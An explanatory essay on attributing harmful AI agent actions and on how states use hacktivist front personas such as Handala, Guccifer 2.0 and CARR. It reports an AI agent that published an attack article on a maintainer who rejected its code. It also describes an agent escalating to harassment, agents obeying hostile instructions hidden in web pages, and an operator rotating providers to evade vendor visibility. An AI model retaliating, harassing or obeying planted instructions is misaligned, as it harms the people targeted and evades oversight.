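# Deniable Proxies and the Attribution of Harmful AI Agent Actions

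## From the machine to the sponsor: what attribution has to establish

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an action, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators do it after break-ins, data thefts, website outages and online harassment campaigns. It is difficult partly because people can act through machines that belong to others, and partly because some work hard to look like somebody else.

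One common disguise is the hacktivist group, which disrupts websites or online services to promote an ideological cause. MLex's *Ransomware, AI tools, hacktivism notable among EU cyber concerns, ENISA says* (2025) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency attributed almost 80 percent of a year's cyber incidents in the EU to such groups. Some are what they appear to be, but others are front personas, invented public identities through which a state body acts. A single government may run dozens of them, as the security firm Check Point Research has described. States also use proxies, which are real groups outside the government that act for it or to its benefit. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes proxies ranging from thinly veiled arms of a security service to independent outfits that work much like contractors. Fronts and proxies both give a state plausible deniability, meaning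 that it can deny involvement and nobody can disprove the denial to the audience that matters.

AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and acts through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Its deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and controls the account or machines behind it. The deployer may in turn have a sponsor, a state or organisation that directs, pays or tolerates it. The question is whether a front that hides the sponsor of human hackers would hide an agent's deployer or sponsor equally well.

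### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. As Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the model can output a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry it out. That software, usually called the harness, sends text to the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply requests (a web search, an email, a piece of code), adds the result to the next message and repeats the process until the task is done.

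The AI developer Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), divides an AI agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach). In its example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system rejects a hotel bill. The agent may notice that it does not know the spending limit and ask whether it should look up the company's policy. Because an agent can take steps like this that nobody scripted, a harmful step does not prove that anyone ordered it.

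Attribution depends more on who controls each part of an agent than on how the parts are engineered. The harness, instructions and tools usually sit on machines that the deployer owns or rents, but the model often runs elsewhere. Most capable models are too large or too closely guarded for deployers to run themselves, so the harness sends each request over the internet to a model vendor, a company that runs the model on its own servers and records each call against a customer account. The same is true of openly published models when a hosting company runs them for the customer. With a self-hosted model, the deployer runs the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on machines it controls, so no vendor sees the calls.

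### Five separate questions

"Who did it?" can mean several things even when everyone involved is human. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the security scholar Herbert Lin (2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who launched the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible for it. Lin illustrates the difference with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, has done nothing wrong. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken over her computer from Greece. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility but never mentioned hacking.

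Finding Karen's computer does not identify George, and finding George does not reveal who he was working for. Lin adds that even when all these facts are known, a person could still plausibly argue that Greece, China, the crime group or Russia is responsible.

An agent adds a layer that Lin's scheme did not need, although he did mention in passing that a perpetrator might be a program that someone had set to run by itself. At a workshop which it described in *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology heard a warning of a growing "traceability crisis", because current login and logging practices assume that an identifiable human carries out each online action. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, gave the missing layer a definition. Agent attribution, in their sense, starts from an interaction that somebody has observed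 and works back to the operator who deployed the agent, by way of the account behind the model calls. Putting their layer together with Lin's gives five questions:

1. Which machines acted?
2. Which agent was it, and on which model did it run?
3. Which vendor account did the agent use?
4. Which deployer set it running?
5. Which sponsor, if any, stood behind the deployer?

### A harassment campaign, question by question

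Suppose a ferry company is caught up in a dispute over a route through waters that a neighbouring state claims. Over one week, forty of its employees receive hostile emails and social media messages that quote their public profiles and urge them to resign. Anyone who answers gets a fluent reply within seconds, at any hour. A previously unknown group called Open Strait claims responsibility on a new website and describes the campaign as a citizens' protest.

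A contractor paid by the neighbouring state's security service started an agent on a rented server. The agent writes its messages with a vendor's model, through an account in the name of a design studio whose owner knows nothing about it. The ferry company knows none of this at first.

The recipient can learn something about the machines straight away, because its mail server keeps the address from which each email arrived. Those addresses belong to a hosting firm abroad. The police may obtain the firm's customer record through that country's authorities, if they cooperate. Lin notes that such a trail can end if a provider keeps its address logs only briefly or has many customers share one address. Even a complete answer would only be about a rented server, whose address cannot show whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

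The company can use an agent's messages and their timing to recognise it. A case from February 2026 shows the limits of this evidence. An agent under the name MJ Rathbun had offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, and when the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned the code down, the agent published a long article attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh plotted the account's public activity and found that it had been active day and night at regular intervals for 59 hours, with the article appearing eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is certainly good evidence of automation, since nobody works at an even pace for 59 hours. But he could not tell from it who ran the agent, or whether that person had ordered the attack. The AI Incident Database entry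 *Incident 1373* lists the deployer and the language model as unknown.

Hugging Face points out that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. The style of the ferry company's hate mail is therefore a weak clue to which vendor's model produced it.

Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor records the input, output, time, session number and account for each call, so it probably has the text of the hostile messages under the design studio's account. But it can't see what the agent did with that text. A harsh email to a ferry worker looks much like a scene from a novel, and the session is one among an enormous number. The ferry company knows about the harm but not which vendor to ask, and the vendor doesn't know that any harm occurred. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. It can persist even after a victim has detected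 and stopped an attack, as Hugging Face did when an agent broke into its systems in July 2026.

The gap widens if the deployer splits the work among several providers. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A self-hosted model leaves no vendor record, so the question about the account cannot be answered.

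If the vendor does find the session, it has the name of a design studio whose owner is as innocent as Karen in Arkansas. Lin compares the problem to a car that kills a pedestrian, where identifying the owner doesn't establish who was driving. To trace the account to the contractor, investigators need payment records, login records, the hosting firm's files or the contents of the rented server. The best evidence, the contractor's instructions to the agent, is on machines that the contractor controls and can wipe.

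Those instructions bear on intent as well as identity. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent whose task is to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages work, so it escalates into harassment, though its deployer never wanted that. An agent may also follow hostile instructions that a third party has hidden in a web page. To the recipient, either case can look like a deliberate campaign. In the Matplotlib affair, the operator eventually came forward anonymously and published the agent's personality file, which included plain-English instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. He said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. Shambaugh believed him, but outsiders have little evidence beyond the operator's word and still do not know his name.

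Investigators must still establish the neighbouring state's role. The evidence consists of orders, payments and conversations, and the contractor and the security service that hold it will not release it. The vendor's log may contain no reference to a government. Investigators therefore have to draw on informants, intercepted communications and the history of earlier operations, and consider who benefits from frightening ferry workers.

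Attribution also requires deciding how much involvement makes a state responsible. Lin, drawing on a scale by the researcher Jason Healey, sets out degrees of state involvement. A state may be unable to detect hackers on its territory, or may forbid them but be unable to enforce the ban. It may tolerate them, encourage them, direct them, or do the hacking itself. In the ferry case the state pays the contractor, which is near the top of the scale. If the security service had only known about the campaign and let it run, the machines, the agent, the account and the deployer would be the same, but governments could reasonably disagree about whether to hold the state responsible. Lin thinks no amount of technical forensic information will settle where on the scale responsibility begins.

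Investigators can sometimes answer a later question while an earlier one stays open. Lin's example is the 2013 report in which the security firm Mandiant traced years of commercial espionage to a unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant relied on evidence such as blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and a match between the stolen material and China's industrial priorities. It had high confidence in the unit but was far less certain of the individual hackers' real names. So a missing vendor account does not by itself protect a sponsor. It removes one source of evidence, and how much that matters depends on what else the investigators have.

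### Stopping, punishing and blaming

How much of this the ferry company and its government need to establish depends on what they want to do.

Victims who only want the messages to stop need to establish very little. Lin's systems administrator, watching an intruder delete his files, wants the computer in Arkansas off his network and does not care for the moment whether Karen is guilty. The ferry company can likewise block the server. If the agent depends on a vendor's model, the vendor can suspend the account once it has found it, and the agent loses its model wherever the harness is running. Errors here do fairly little harm, since a vendor can restore an account that it suspended by mistake. The relief may be short, because the deployer can rent another server or switch to another account.

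Only a person or a company that legally exists can be punished. In the United States, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The design studio's name on an account would not be enough to convict anyone. Prosecutors would have to prove that the contractor was operating the agent and, for many offences, that he intended the harassment, which again raises the problem of the agent's instructions. They can, however, take years to build the case.

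Blaming a state usually doesn't involve a judge, and Lin argues that the working standard for national security decisions is whether the decision is reasonable given everything known. US intelligence agencies express their judgments as high, moderate or low confidence, and by their own guidelines even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong. Leaders want more confidence when the response is more severe, such as a military strike rather than a diplomatic protest, and when the accused state is more powerful. Speed also matters, because a long delay probably weakens a government's case that a forceful response counts as self-defence, although Lin finds it unclear whether delay also makes the response a weaker deterrent. Lin concludes that the hard part is making an attribution that is both prompt and high-confidence.

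The public tends to expect courtroom evidence. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 break-in at Sony Pictures, critics called the published evidence weak and pointed to a disgruntled insider instead. Officials could not easily answer because publishing more would have exposed how they knew. A government can therefore be sure who was responsible but unable to prove it publicly. In that situation, a front persona is useful to a sponsor even if it never fools an intelligence agency. But the sponsor seldom knows which mistakes its people have made or what the other side has collected, so it cannot be sure beforehand that its denial will hold.

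## How states use hacktivist fronts

### Four arrangements behind one kind of website

Open Strait claims responsibility for the campaign against the ferry company. Its website would look much the same whether the people running it were real activists, activists taking instructions from a security service, the service's own officers, or someone trying to get another group blamed. The right response depends on who runs it. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* points out that an attack by unconnected volunteers calls for a criminal investigation, while an attack by an intelligence service posing as volunteers is a matter for counter-intelligence, diplomacy and international law.

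A tolerated group picks its own targets, and the state does not stop it. In June 2022 Lithuania stopped the rail transit of sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of Russia. Russian leaders warned of consequences, pro-Russian groups announced attacks on Lithuanian organisations, and the attacks continued until the two governments reached an agreement. Kapellmann Zafra, Wahlstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Global Revival of Hacktivism Requires Increased Vigilance from Defenders*, treat this as a case of hacktivists following their leaders' speeches without receiving orders. They think most groups that side with a government probably work this way.

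A directed group also consists of people outside the government, but officials tell them what to attack or pay them to attack it. The contractor in the ferry case is a directed proxy. Open Strait is only a name he uses, and it has no members.

Officers may also run a persona themselves. In the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, the hackers wiped computers and leaked files under the name Guardians of Peace.

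A false flag is evidence planted to implicate a different, real actor. The contractor would be using one if he wrote his messages so that the police suspected an existing fishermen's union. Most personas are not false flags, because an invented group implicates nobody in particular, but some come close. In 2015, while Saudi Arabia was fighting a war in Yemen, a "Yemen Cyber Army" claimed to have hacked a pan-Arab newspaper and the Saudi foreign ministry. The group was invented, but its name pointed to Yemenis, who had an obvious motive. Reporters soon found evidence that the hackers were Iranian. *Attributing digital covert action* (2024), a study of the leak of Saudi documents that followed, attributes at least one part of the wider campaign to Iranian intelligence.

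### Healey's spectrum of state responsibility

Most analysts order these relationships on Jason Healey's ten-step spectrum, which Lin condenses in his list of degrees of involvement. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) criticized "attribution fixation", the belief that nobody can judge which country was behind an attack until forensic work has identified the attacking machines. He argued that policymakers often need to know whom to blame more than who did it, and that they should start by holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out.

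| Step | What the government does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Independent group |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but lacks the means | Independent group |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | Tolerated group |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers but leaves control to them | Tolerated group |
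| 5. State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Between tolerated and directed |
| 6. State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Directed group |
| 7. State-ordered | Tells proxies to attack on its behalf | Directed group |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own forces, which attack without approval | Officers acting alone, perhaps behind a persona |
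| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | Persona that officers run, if they use one |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together | Officers and outsiders behind one name |

False flags do not belong in the table because the spectrum measures how much control a state has, while a false flag concerns who gets blamed. Criminal gangs and army units can both plant misleading evidence.

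The spectrum is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what dealings a group has had with officials. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* uses it to sort Russian groups into three categories. Fronts for the intelligence services occupy steps seven to ten, groups with government connections correspond to steps three and six, and ideologues and ordinary criminals correspond to steps two and three. A group at step three, "state-ignored", could therefore belong to either of the last two categories. Relationships also change. Russian military intelligence once took over a network of hijacked devices that an unconnected criminal had built and used it for espionage, possibly without his knowledge.

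### What a persona does

A persona usually begins by claiming responsibility for an attack. Many victims keep quiet about a break-in, and an intelligence service can hardly announce its own, but a supposed group of volunteers can post about it within minutes. Security researchers call this "telegraphing success," meaning that the public learns the attack happened and worked.

The persona also provides an apparent motive for the attack. In late 2023, hackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers broke into equipment at US water utilities and left the message "You have been hacked, down with Israel". The equipment was made by an Israeli company, Unitronics, so reporters could explain the attack as a protest about Gaza without involving a government. According to *Beyond Hacktivism*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the hackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices, 34 of them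 in the US water and wastewater sector. The US Treasury later sanctioned six officials of the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard over the operation.

Stolen data backs up the claim, and releasing it in instalments can keep the story in the news. Operators can also mix in forgeries. In January 2013 somebody posted files from a British defence contractor, Britam, including an alleged email about a Washington-approved plan to stage a chemical attack in Syria. The notes to *Attributing digital covert action* record that the Daily Mail published the story, withdrew it in April and paid £110,000 to settle a libel claim. In the meantime, the Sunday Times had reported that Iran faked the plot.

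Much of the damage then comes from press coverage, which gives operators a strong reason to exaggerate. After hackers crippled the Ukrainian phone company Kyivstar in December 2023, a persona called Solntsepek claimed the attack. The new head of Killnet, a fading pro-Russian group, then claimed that Killnet had played a leading role, although Ukraine's security service held Russian military intelligence responsible. FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, describes an Iranian claim of an attack that never happened but fooled Western news outlets and even some threat analysts (FDD, 2026). A claim of responsibility is therefore poor evidence of who carried out an attack, or that one happened at all.

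Finally, the operators can drop the name and start another while keeping the same hackers, tools and methods. DomainTools, an internet-records company, assesses in *Handala* (2026) that several names linked to Iran's intelligence ministry are interchangeable covers for a single capability, which lets the ministry give each audience its own message. But operators who drop a name that reporters recognise lose the attention it gets.

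### Homeland Justice and Handala

On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four domains from Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. It alleged that the ministry had used them to claim credit for hacks, publish stolen data and call for the killing of journalists, dissidents and Israelis. The domains were Justicehomeland, Karmabelow80, Handala-Hack and Handala-Redwanted.

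The earliest events in the case took place in Albania, which hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK). In July 2022, shortly before a conference MEK members were due to attend, hackers knocked some Albanian government services offline. In September they hit a system that handles passport checks and searches for fugitives. The US cybersecurity agency later found that Iranian hackers had been inside Albania's networks for more than a year, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. On both occasions, the Justicehomeland site claimed the theft of government documents under the name Homeland Justice, which suggests a group of patriots rather than a foreign government. The Justice Department thinks the motive was Albania's support for the MEK. Alfa Press' *Covert operation* (2026), an Albanian news report on the court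 papers, reports that an undercover FBI agent bought data about Albanian citizens from the hackers.

Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) traces the personas that followed to one cluster of hackers, which the security firm links to a division of the ministry. One persona, KarmaBelow, used destructive malware against the Israeli government. Another, Handala, appeared on the messaging service Telegram on December 18, 2023, about ten weeks after the Gaza war began. It took its name from a cartoon boy who is a symbol of Palestinian resistance, and it presented itself as an independent group retaliating for Gaza. Homeland Justice remained active, and in 2024 its Telegram channel promoted another persona that offered $70,000 to anyone who injured an MEK leader.

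Handala became much more aggressive after war broke out between the United States and Iran on February 28, 2026. Around March 1, an email account in its name sent death threats to two victims, one in the United States. The sender claimed to have given their addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and offered $250,000 for their killing. By March 9, Handala had published on its sites the names and personal details of about 190 people it linked to the Israeli military or government. It had also claimed to have stolen 851 gigabytes of data from a Hasidic Jewish community and warned that no place was safe for its members.

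On March 11 the persona claimed a destructive attack on an American medical technology firm, as revenge for cyberattacks on Iran's allies. The Justice Department does not name the firm, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the details match the attack on Stryker, a Michigan company that makes hospital equipment. The hackers misused the company's own software for managing staff devices, which can erase them remotely. The Record reports that more than 200,000 devices were erased, while Cybersecurity Dive reports only thousands. Prosecutors said the attack also affected patients, as some Maryland hospitals cut their connections to the company as a precaution and clinicians had to fall back on radio consultations and verbal descriptions.

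According to the Justice Department, the FBI found three links between the domains:

- They shared leak sites, where the stolen data appeared.
- They shared ranges of internet addresses in Iran.
- Their operators followed the same "playbook" of destructive attacks combined with psychological operations by fake hacktivists, who used the stolen data.

The shared leak sites are good evidence that the same people ran the domains, and the addresses point to Iran. A playbook is weaker evidence on its own because others could copy it. None of the three shows that a ministry, rather than another body in Iran, was responsible. For that, the public has to rely on a partly redacted 40-page affidavit and the government's word. A judge can issue a seizure warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard than conviction requires. Even so, the announcement officially linked Handala to the Iranian government.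 Before the seizure, CSIS had listed it among groups that nobody had officially tied to that government.

Handala kept operating after the seizure. Its operators wrote on Telegram that the group was more than a website and a set of domains (The National, 2026), and they soon had a new site running. The US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind such attacks. FDD argues that the United States should go after the companies that host the sites, since registering a new domain is easy. The persona also continued after the loss of senior people. According to Recorded Future, Israeli airstrikes in early March killed Seyed Yahya Hosseini Panjaki, the deputy minister in charge of the division behind it.

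In April a new "Handala Popular Resistance Front" claimed to have burned a car belonging to an officer of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. If the claim is true, it was the first physical attack openly claimed under the Handala name. Recorded Future assesses that the front is likely another of the ministry's personas, and that the ministry is also using the Handala name to help recruit people for paid attacks and spying. It believes the ministry used pro-Palestinian symbolism as cover until 2025 and has since used the brand openly for psychological effect. Iranian media now describe Handala as a strategic front of Iran's alliance against the United States and Israel.

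The ministry kept the Handala name and expanded its use after the FBI exposed it, which suggests that personas are not simply disposable. The war raised Handala's profile at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the publicity around the seizure contributed, but exposure plainly did not make the name worthless.

### Russian fronts, with and without real members

Guccifer 2.0, an early Russian example, was an online persona that posed as a Romanian with no strong political leanings. In 2016 it claimed the break-in at the US Democratic National Committee and passed stolen documents to The Hill, a Washington newspaper. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recounts that the security firm CrowdStrike and others linked the hack to two Russian hacker groups, while Vladimir Putin praised the leaks as a public good and denied that the Russian state was behind them. The cover story was weak almost from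 the start, but the documents were real and the leaks did damage anyway. On July 22 WikiLeaks published more than 18,000 of the committee's emails. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, key officials resigned as a result and the party formally apologised to Bernie Sanders.

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, fronts that claim to be Russian patriots have become more common. One of them, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR), floods websites with traffic to knock them offline, publishes stolen data and has attacked industrial equipment. Google's researchers tie it to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. In one case CARR announced that an attack had succeeded before Sandworm had finished carrying it out. Any state that uses a persona runs this risk, because the persona's claims can be evidence of who is behind it. CARR does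 not seem to consist only of officers, though. The US Treasury sanctioned two alleged members by name over attacks on water storage facilities in Texas. If both findings are right, CARR is close to step ten on Healey's spectrum, with officers and outsiders working under one name.

NoName057(16) relies on volunteers. Anyone can install its program, DDoSia, which attacks websites chosen by the group, and users can propose targets. One of the group's leaders is a former CARR administrator. *Hacktivism In Russian Cyber Strategy* found little evidence of direct contact between NoName057(16) and the intelligence services, and inferred a link mainly from the group's associations. In December 2025 US prosecutors named NoName057(16) and CARR in criminal charges and alleged that the Russian government backed them. Even if the allegation is true, most of the people running DDoSia may be the volunteers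 they claim to be. This makes the group's denials harder to refute than Handala's, because tracing an attack to one of these people would lead an investigator to a real volunteer.

A front can also recruit people who do not know it is a front. Suppose Russian operators opened a research centre abroad and hired local staff without telling them who was paying. A journalist visiting the centre would meet researchers who sincerely denied any connection with Russia. If the operators also gave the centre forged documents to publish as leaks, they would not need hackers.

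### What a thin disguise is still good for

Most of the fronts described here failed to give a state plausible deniability, which is usually said to be their purpose. Governments or security firms publicly named a state behind Guardians of Peace, Guccifer 2.0, CARR and Handala. The sample is biased, though, because an operation that stayed secret would not appear in it.

Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that long before the internet, people could see who was behind some covert operations even though the responsible government did not acknowledge them. They say the US National Security Council's 1948 definition confused being hidden with being unacknowledged. It defined covert operations as ones in which American responsibility is not evident and which the government can plausibly disclaim if they are uncovered. Many of the best-known covert actions of the Cold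 War were visible but unacknowledged. American newspapers reported the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and by the 1980s senators were touring the Afghan border to see a supposedly secret war. By 1964, British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if there was arguable evidence but ministers could still get away with a denial in Parliament.

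They also make the bolder claim that states sometimes gain from being suspected. A state can show an opponent that it is willing to act while leaving both sides a way to avoid open war. This only works if the opponent understands the message. President Nasser of Egypt evidently did, since he sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen. British special forces' raids against Indonesia in the same period had less effect because communication within the Indonesian army was poor. Suspicion can also make a state look stronger than it is. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, hinted that Britain was doing more than it was by refusing to deny that it was arming the Afghan resistance, partly because a denial would have removed an incentive for the Soviet Union to negotiate. An Iranian persona achieves a similar effect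 when it claims an attack that never happened.

The British cases are the best evidence for this argument, because historians can read the officials' own papers. For Russia and Iran, analysts infer the motive from the result, but a state that benefits from suspicion may have tried to hide its role and failed.

Cormac and Aldrich accept that open secrecy makes covert action less precise, encourages conspiracy theories and may raise the risk of conflict in the long run. Exposure can also unite the victims. De Buchet (2025) argues in *Crisis of Secrecy* that better attribution has significantly strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia, and that the Kremlin has reacted by exploiting operations that others can identify but that it never acknowledges.

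A thin disguise does little against intelligence agencies and specialist security firms, but it may work on several other audiences that matter to a sponsor.

A front can also help the government under attack. *Negotiating [Im]plausible Deniability* (Atwell, Portzer and McCurdy, 2021) argues that leaders often know who was responsible while the public remains confused, and that this confusion spares leaders from pressure to retaliate. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked an American outpost in Syria and fought for four hours, with hundreds of casualties. The Kremlin said it only had data on its own armed forces, the American public soon lost interest, and the crisis passed. After the attack on a Saudi oil facility in September 2019, President Trump first said the United States was "locked and loaded", then said it was too early to know for sure whether Iran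 was responsible. A front gives the victim's leaders the same option not to retaliate. But Atwell and colleagues note that proxies can also lead to escalation, since a target that doesn't know who is attacking, or why, may overreact.

A denial can delay a response from the victim's allies. An alliance that acts by consensus can lose weeks while its most cautious members ask for better proof, and Cormac and Aldrich write that Russia can exploit this gap in NATO's decision-making. Denials also affect press coverage, because fair reporting usually means printing the denial next to the accusation.

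Hacktivist fronts also help a state with audiences on its own side. Poznansky (2022), in *Revisiting plausible deniability*, distinguishes a state's attempts to disclaim an operation from its leaders' attempts to protect themselves. A president who calls hackers patriots, as Putin did in 2017, can share in their popularity at home without answering for what they do. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains covert action mainly by the stories that a state needs to tell the audiences on which its power depends. A resistance movement appeals to Handala's sympathisers much more than a department of an Iranian ministry would, and a press release from the US Justice Department is unlikely to change how they see the group.

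The remaining audience is the people the front needs to recruit. A volunteer may install an attack program for a patriotic club but not for military intelligence, and a researcher may take a job at an independent institute but not at a foreign propaganda office. Handala's operators have now partly given up this advantage, because the people running recruitment channels that share its brand say openly that they speak for Iran's intelligence service and promise high pay.

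## How investigators connect a front to a state

Open Strait's website does not name the government that pays for it, so anyone who wants to blame that government has to establish which hackers are behind the persona and whom they work for. Investigators usually identify the hackers by matching the persona's servers, software or habits to operations they already know about. They often identify the hackers but not their employer, because two operations can share a server without anything on it showing who the hackers work for.

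### Attribution as a layered judgement

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve, which is how people often treat it. On the tactical level, forensic specialists work out how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with non-technical information, such as the political situation, and develop competing explanations of the attack. On the strategic level, senior officials decide who was responsible and why, and should press the analysts on weak assumptions. The work can start on any level, since an intelligence agency may expect an attack before anyone sees a technical sign of it.

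Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical evidence to motive. Log files may establish how a program entered a network, but they rarely reveal why. Rid and Buchanan therefore stress what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources that investigators can use in a case. Aperture is their main reason for thinking that states with strong intelligence agencies do better at attribution than even very capable companies.

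A company can still learn a lot by tracing one person. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike started with "cpyy", a username used in a series of break-ins. Registration data linked the name to a man in China, whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Its pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that two rival firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of this kind of research.

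They also warn that investigators tend to find what they expect, and give a hypothetical example involving a front. A group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility for the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Suppose the Saudi government discovered that the group's members were Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia. Officials who already distrusted them might assume that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not support it.

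### Servers and code

Hackers need servers and domain names, and they tend to reuse them because new ones cost time and money. How much investigators can learn from a server depends on how much control the hackers have over it. A hijacked server may lead only to its innocent owner, and a rented one may lead to the hosting firm's records. A server that the hackers own and run themselves may lead to their physical location.

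Reused servers mostly help with the first step. The FBI, for example, linked Handala to Homeland Justice partly through shared leak sites. Timing can strengthen such a link. SentinelOne's *Hacktivism and State-Sponsored Knock-Offs* describes a persona, Anonymous Poland, that released documents from the World Anti-Doping Agency and the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Around the same time, the Russian hacking group Sofacy, also known as Fancy Bear, was registering web addresses that imitated those of both organizations. SentinelOne accepts that this could be a coincidence and counts it only as a soft indicator.

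Shared code is stronger evidence of a link between attacks when the code is rare. Many hackers use the same free tools, so investigators learn very little from finding one of them. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a later spying program, shared key modules that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. But hackers do not always write the code they use. FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several affiliated groups.

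Two personas hostile to Iran, Indra and Predatory Sparrow, are a good test of what code can establish. On July 9, 2021, hackers paralysed Iran's railways with a wiper, a program that destroys data. Station boards told passengers to call a number that belonged to the Supreme Leader's office. SentinelLabs, SentinelOne's research team, learned from test messages left in the wiper that its programmers called it Meteor. An Iranian antivirus company had noticed that a companion program overwrote the same part of the disk as NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. SentinelLabs warned against giving this similarity much weight, since NotPetya's developers had mostly copied the technique from earlier criminal software. It had found no related attacks and called any attribution at that stage "pure speculation".

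A few weeks later, Check Point Research's *Indra* (2021) identified two earlier versions of the wiper, Stardust and Comet, in files that people in Syria had uploaded to a public malware database in 2020. Both contained the word "INDRA", the name of a group that had been boasting on social media since September 2019 about attacks on Syrian companies it accused of working with Iran. Nobody else was known to have used the wiper, and the attackers had followed much the same steps each time. Check Point concluded that Indra had also attacked the railways, although Indra had not claimed that attack.

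SentinelOne later found that slightly altered versions of the same malware also connected Indra to Predatory Sparrow, a persona with its own Telegram channel and campaigns. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists a June 2022 attack on Iran's steel industry under both Meteor and Predatory Sparrow. The overlap is strong evidence that the two personas share a developer, since the wiper was not in general circulation.

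Check Point and SentinelOne disagreed about whether the developer worked for a state. Check Point thought a state was unlikely to be behind Indra because of the quality of its tools, its methods and its social media presence. SentinelOne treated both names as state fronts because they were short-lived and had no history, and because Indra had somehow known exactly which companies allegedly supported Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Syria. SentinelOne has the better argument, because sloppy work does not rule out a state. North Korea's hacktivist covers were thin and unconvincing, and Sofacy's became careless in 2016. Still, a well-informed opposition group could also have known which companies to attack, and neither Check Point nor SentinelOne named a government.

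### Working hours, language and writing style

Investigators look at when hackers work, because hackers with office jobs keep office hours. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' programs checked for instructions during the Shanghai working day, but not at lunchtime, at night or at weekends. Programs also often record when they were compiled (turned from written code into a working file). CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because most of these times fell within Russian working hours. But a time zone covers many countries (Moscow shares its time with Istanbul, Baghdad and Riyadh), and anyone can change a computer's clock. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators widely use such patterns to support a theory, even though the patterns are easy to fake.

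Language clues can also mislead investigators. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), data that a computer automatically adds to a file can reveal the attacker's native language, username, employer's domain name or even the codename of the operation. In 2014 Kaspersky reported that the developers of Careto, a spying program, had used computers with Spanish settings and slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to know. Even if these clues were genuine, they did not identify which of the many Spanish-speaking countries was involved. Attackers may also use another language to disguise their origin. A former official told The Cipher Brief that Iranian hackers often used Arabic in attacks on American banks, and that uncovering the deception took linguists and several other sources of intelligence.

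A persona's public messages give investigators much more text to work with. In a study published in February 2025, Check Point Research tested whether software could use such text to link hacktivist groups to each other. Its researcher, Itay Cohen, picked 35 active accounts that looked potentially state-sponsored, partly based on earlier reports, and collected about 20,000 of their posts from X and Telegram, in languages including English, Russian, Ukrainian, Persian, Hebrew and Hindi.

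The first was topic modelling, which sorts texts by subject without anyone listing the subjects beforehand. Cohen translated the posts into English and removed links, hashtags and emojis. Software converted each post into a series of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and grouped the posts whose numbers were close. It then picked out the words that were common in one group and rare in the others. The groups included 2,775 posts about Russian attacks on Ukrainian websites and 1,205 about leaks and attacks against Israel, while 283 posts did not fit any group. Cohen split, merged and dropped some groups and had a GPT model name those that remained.

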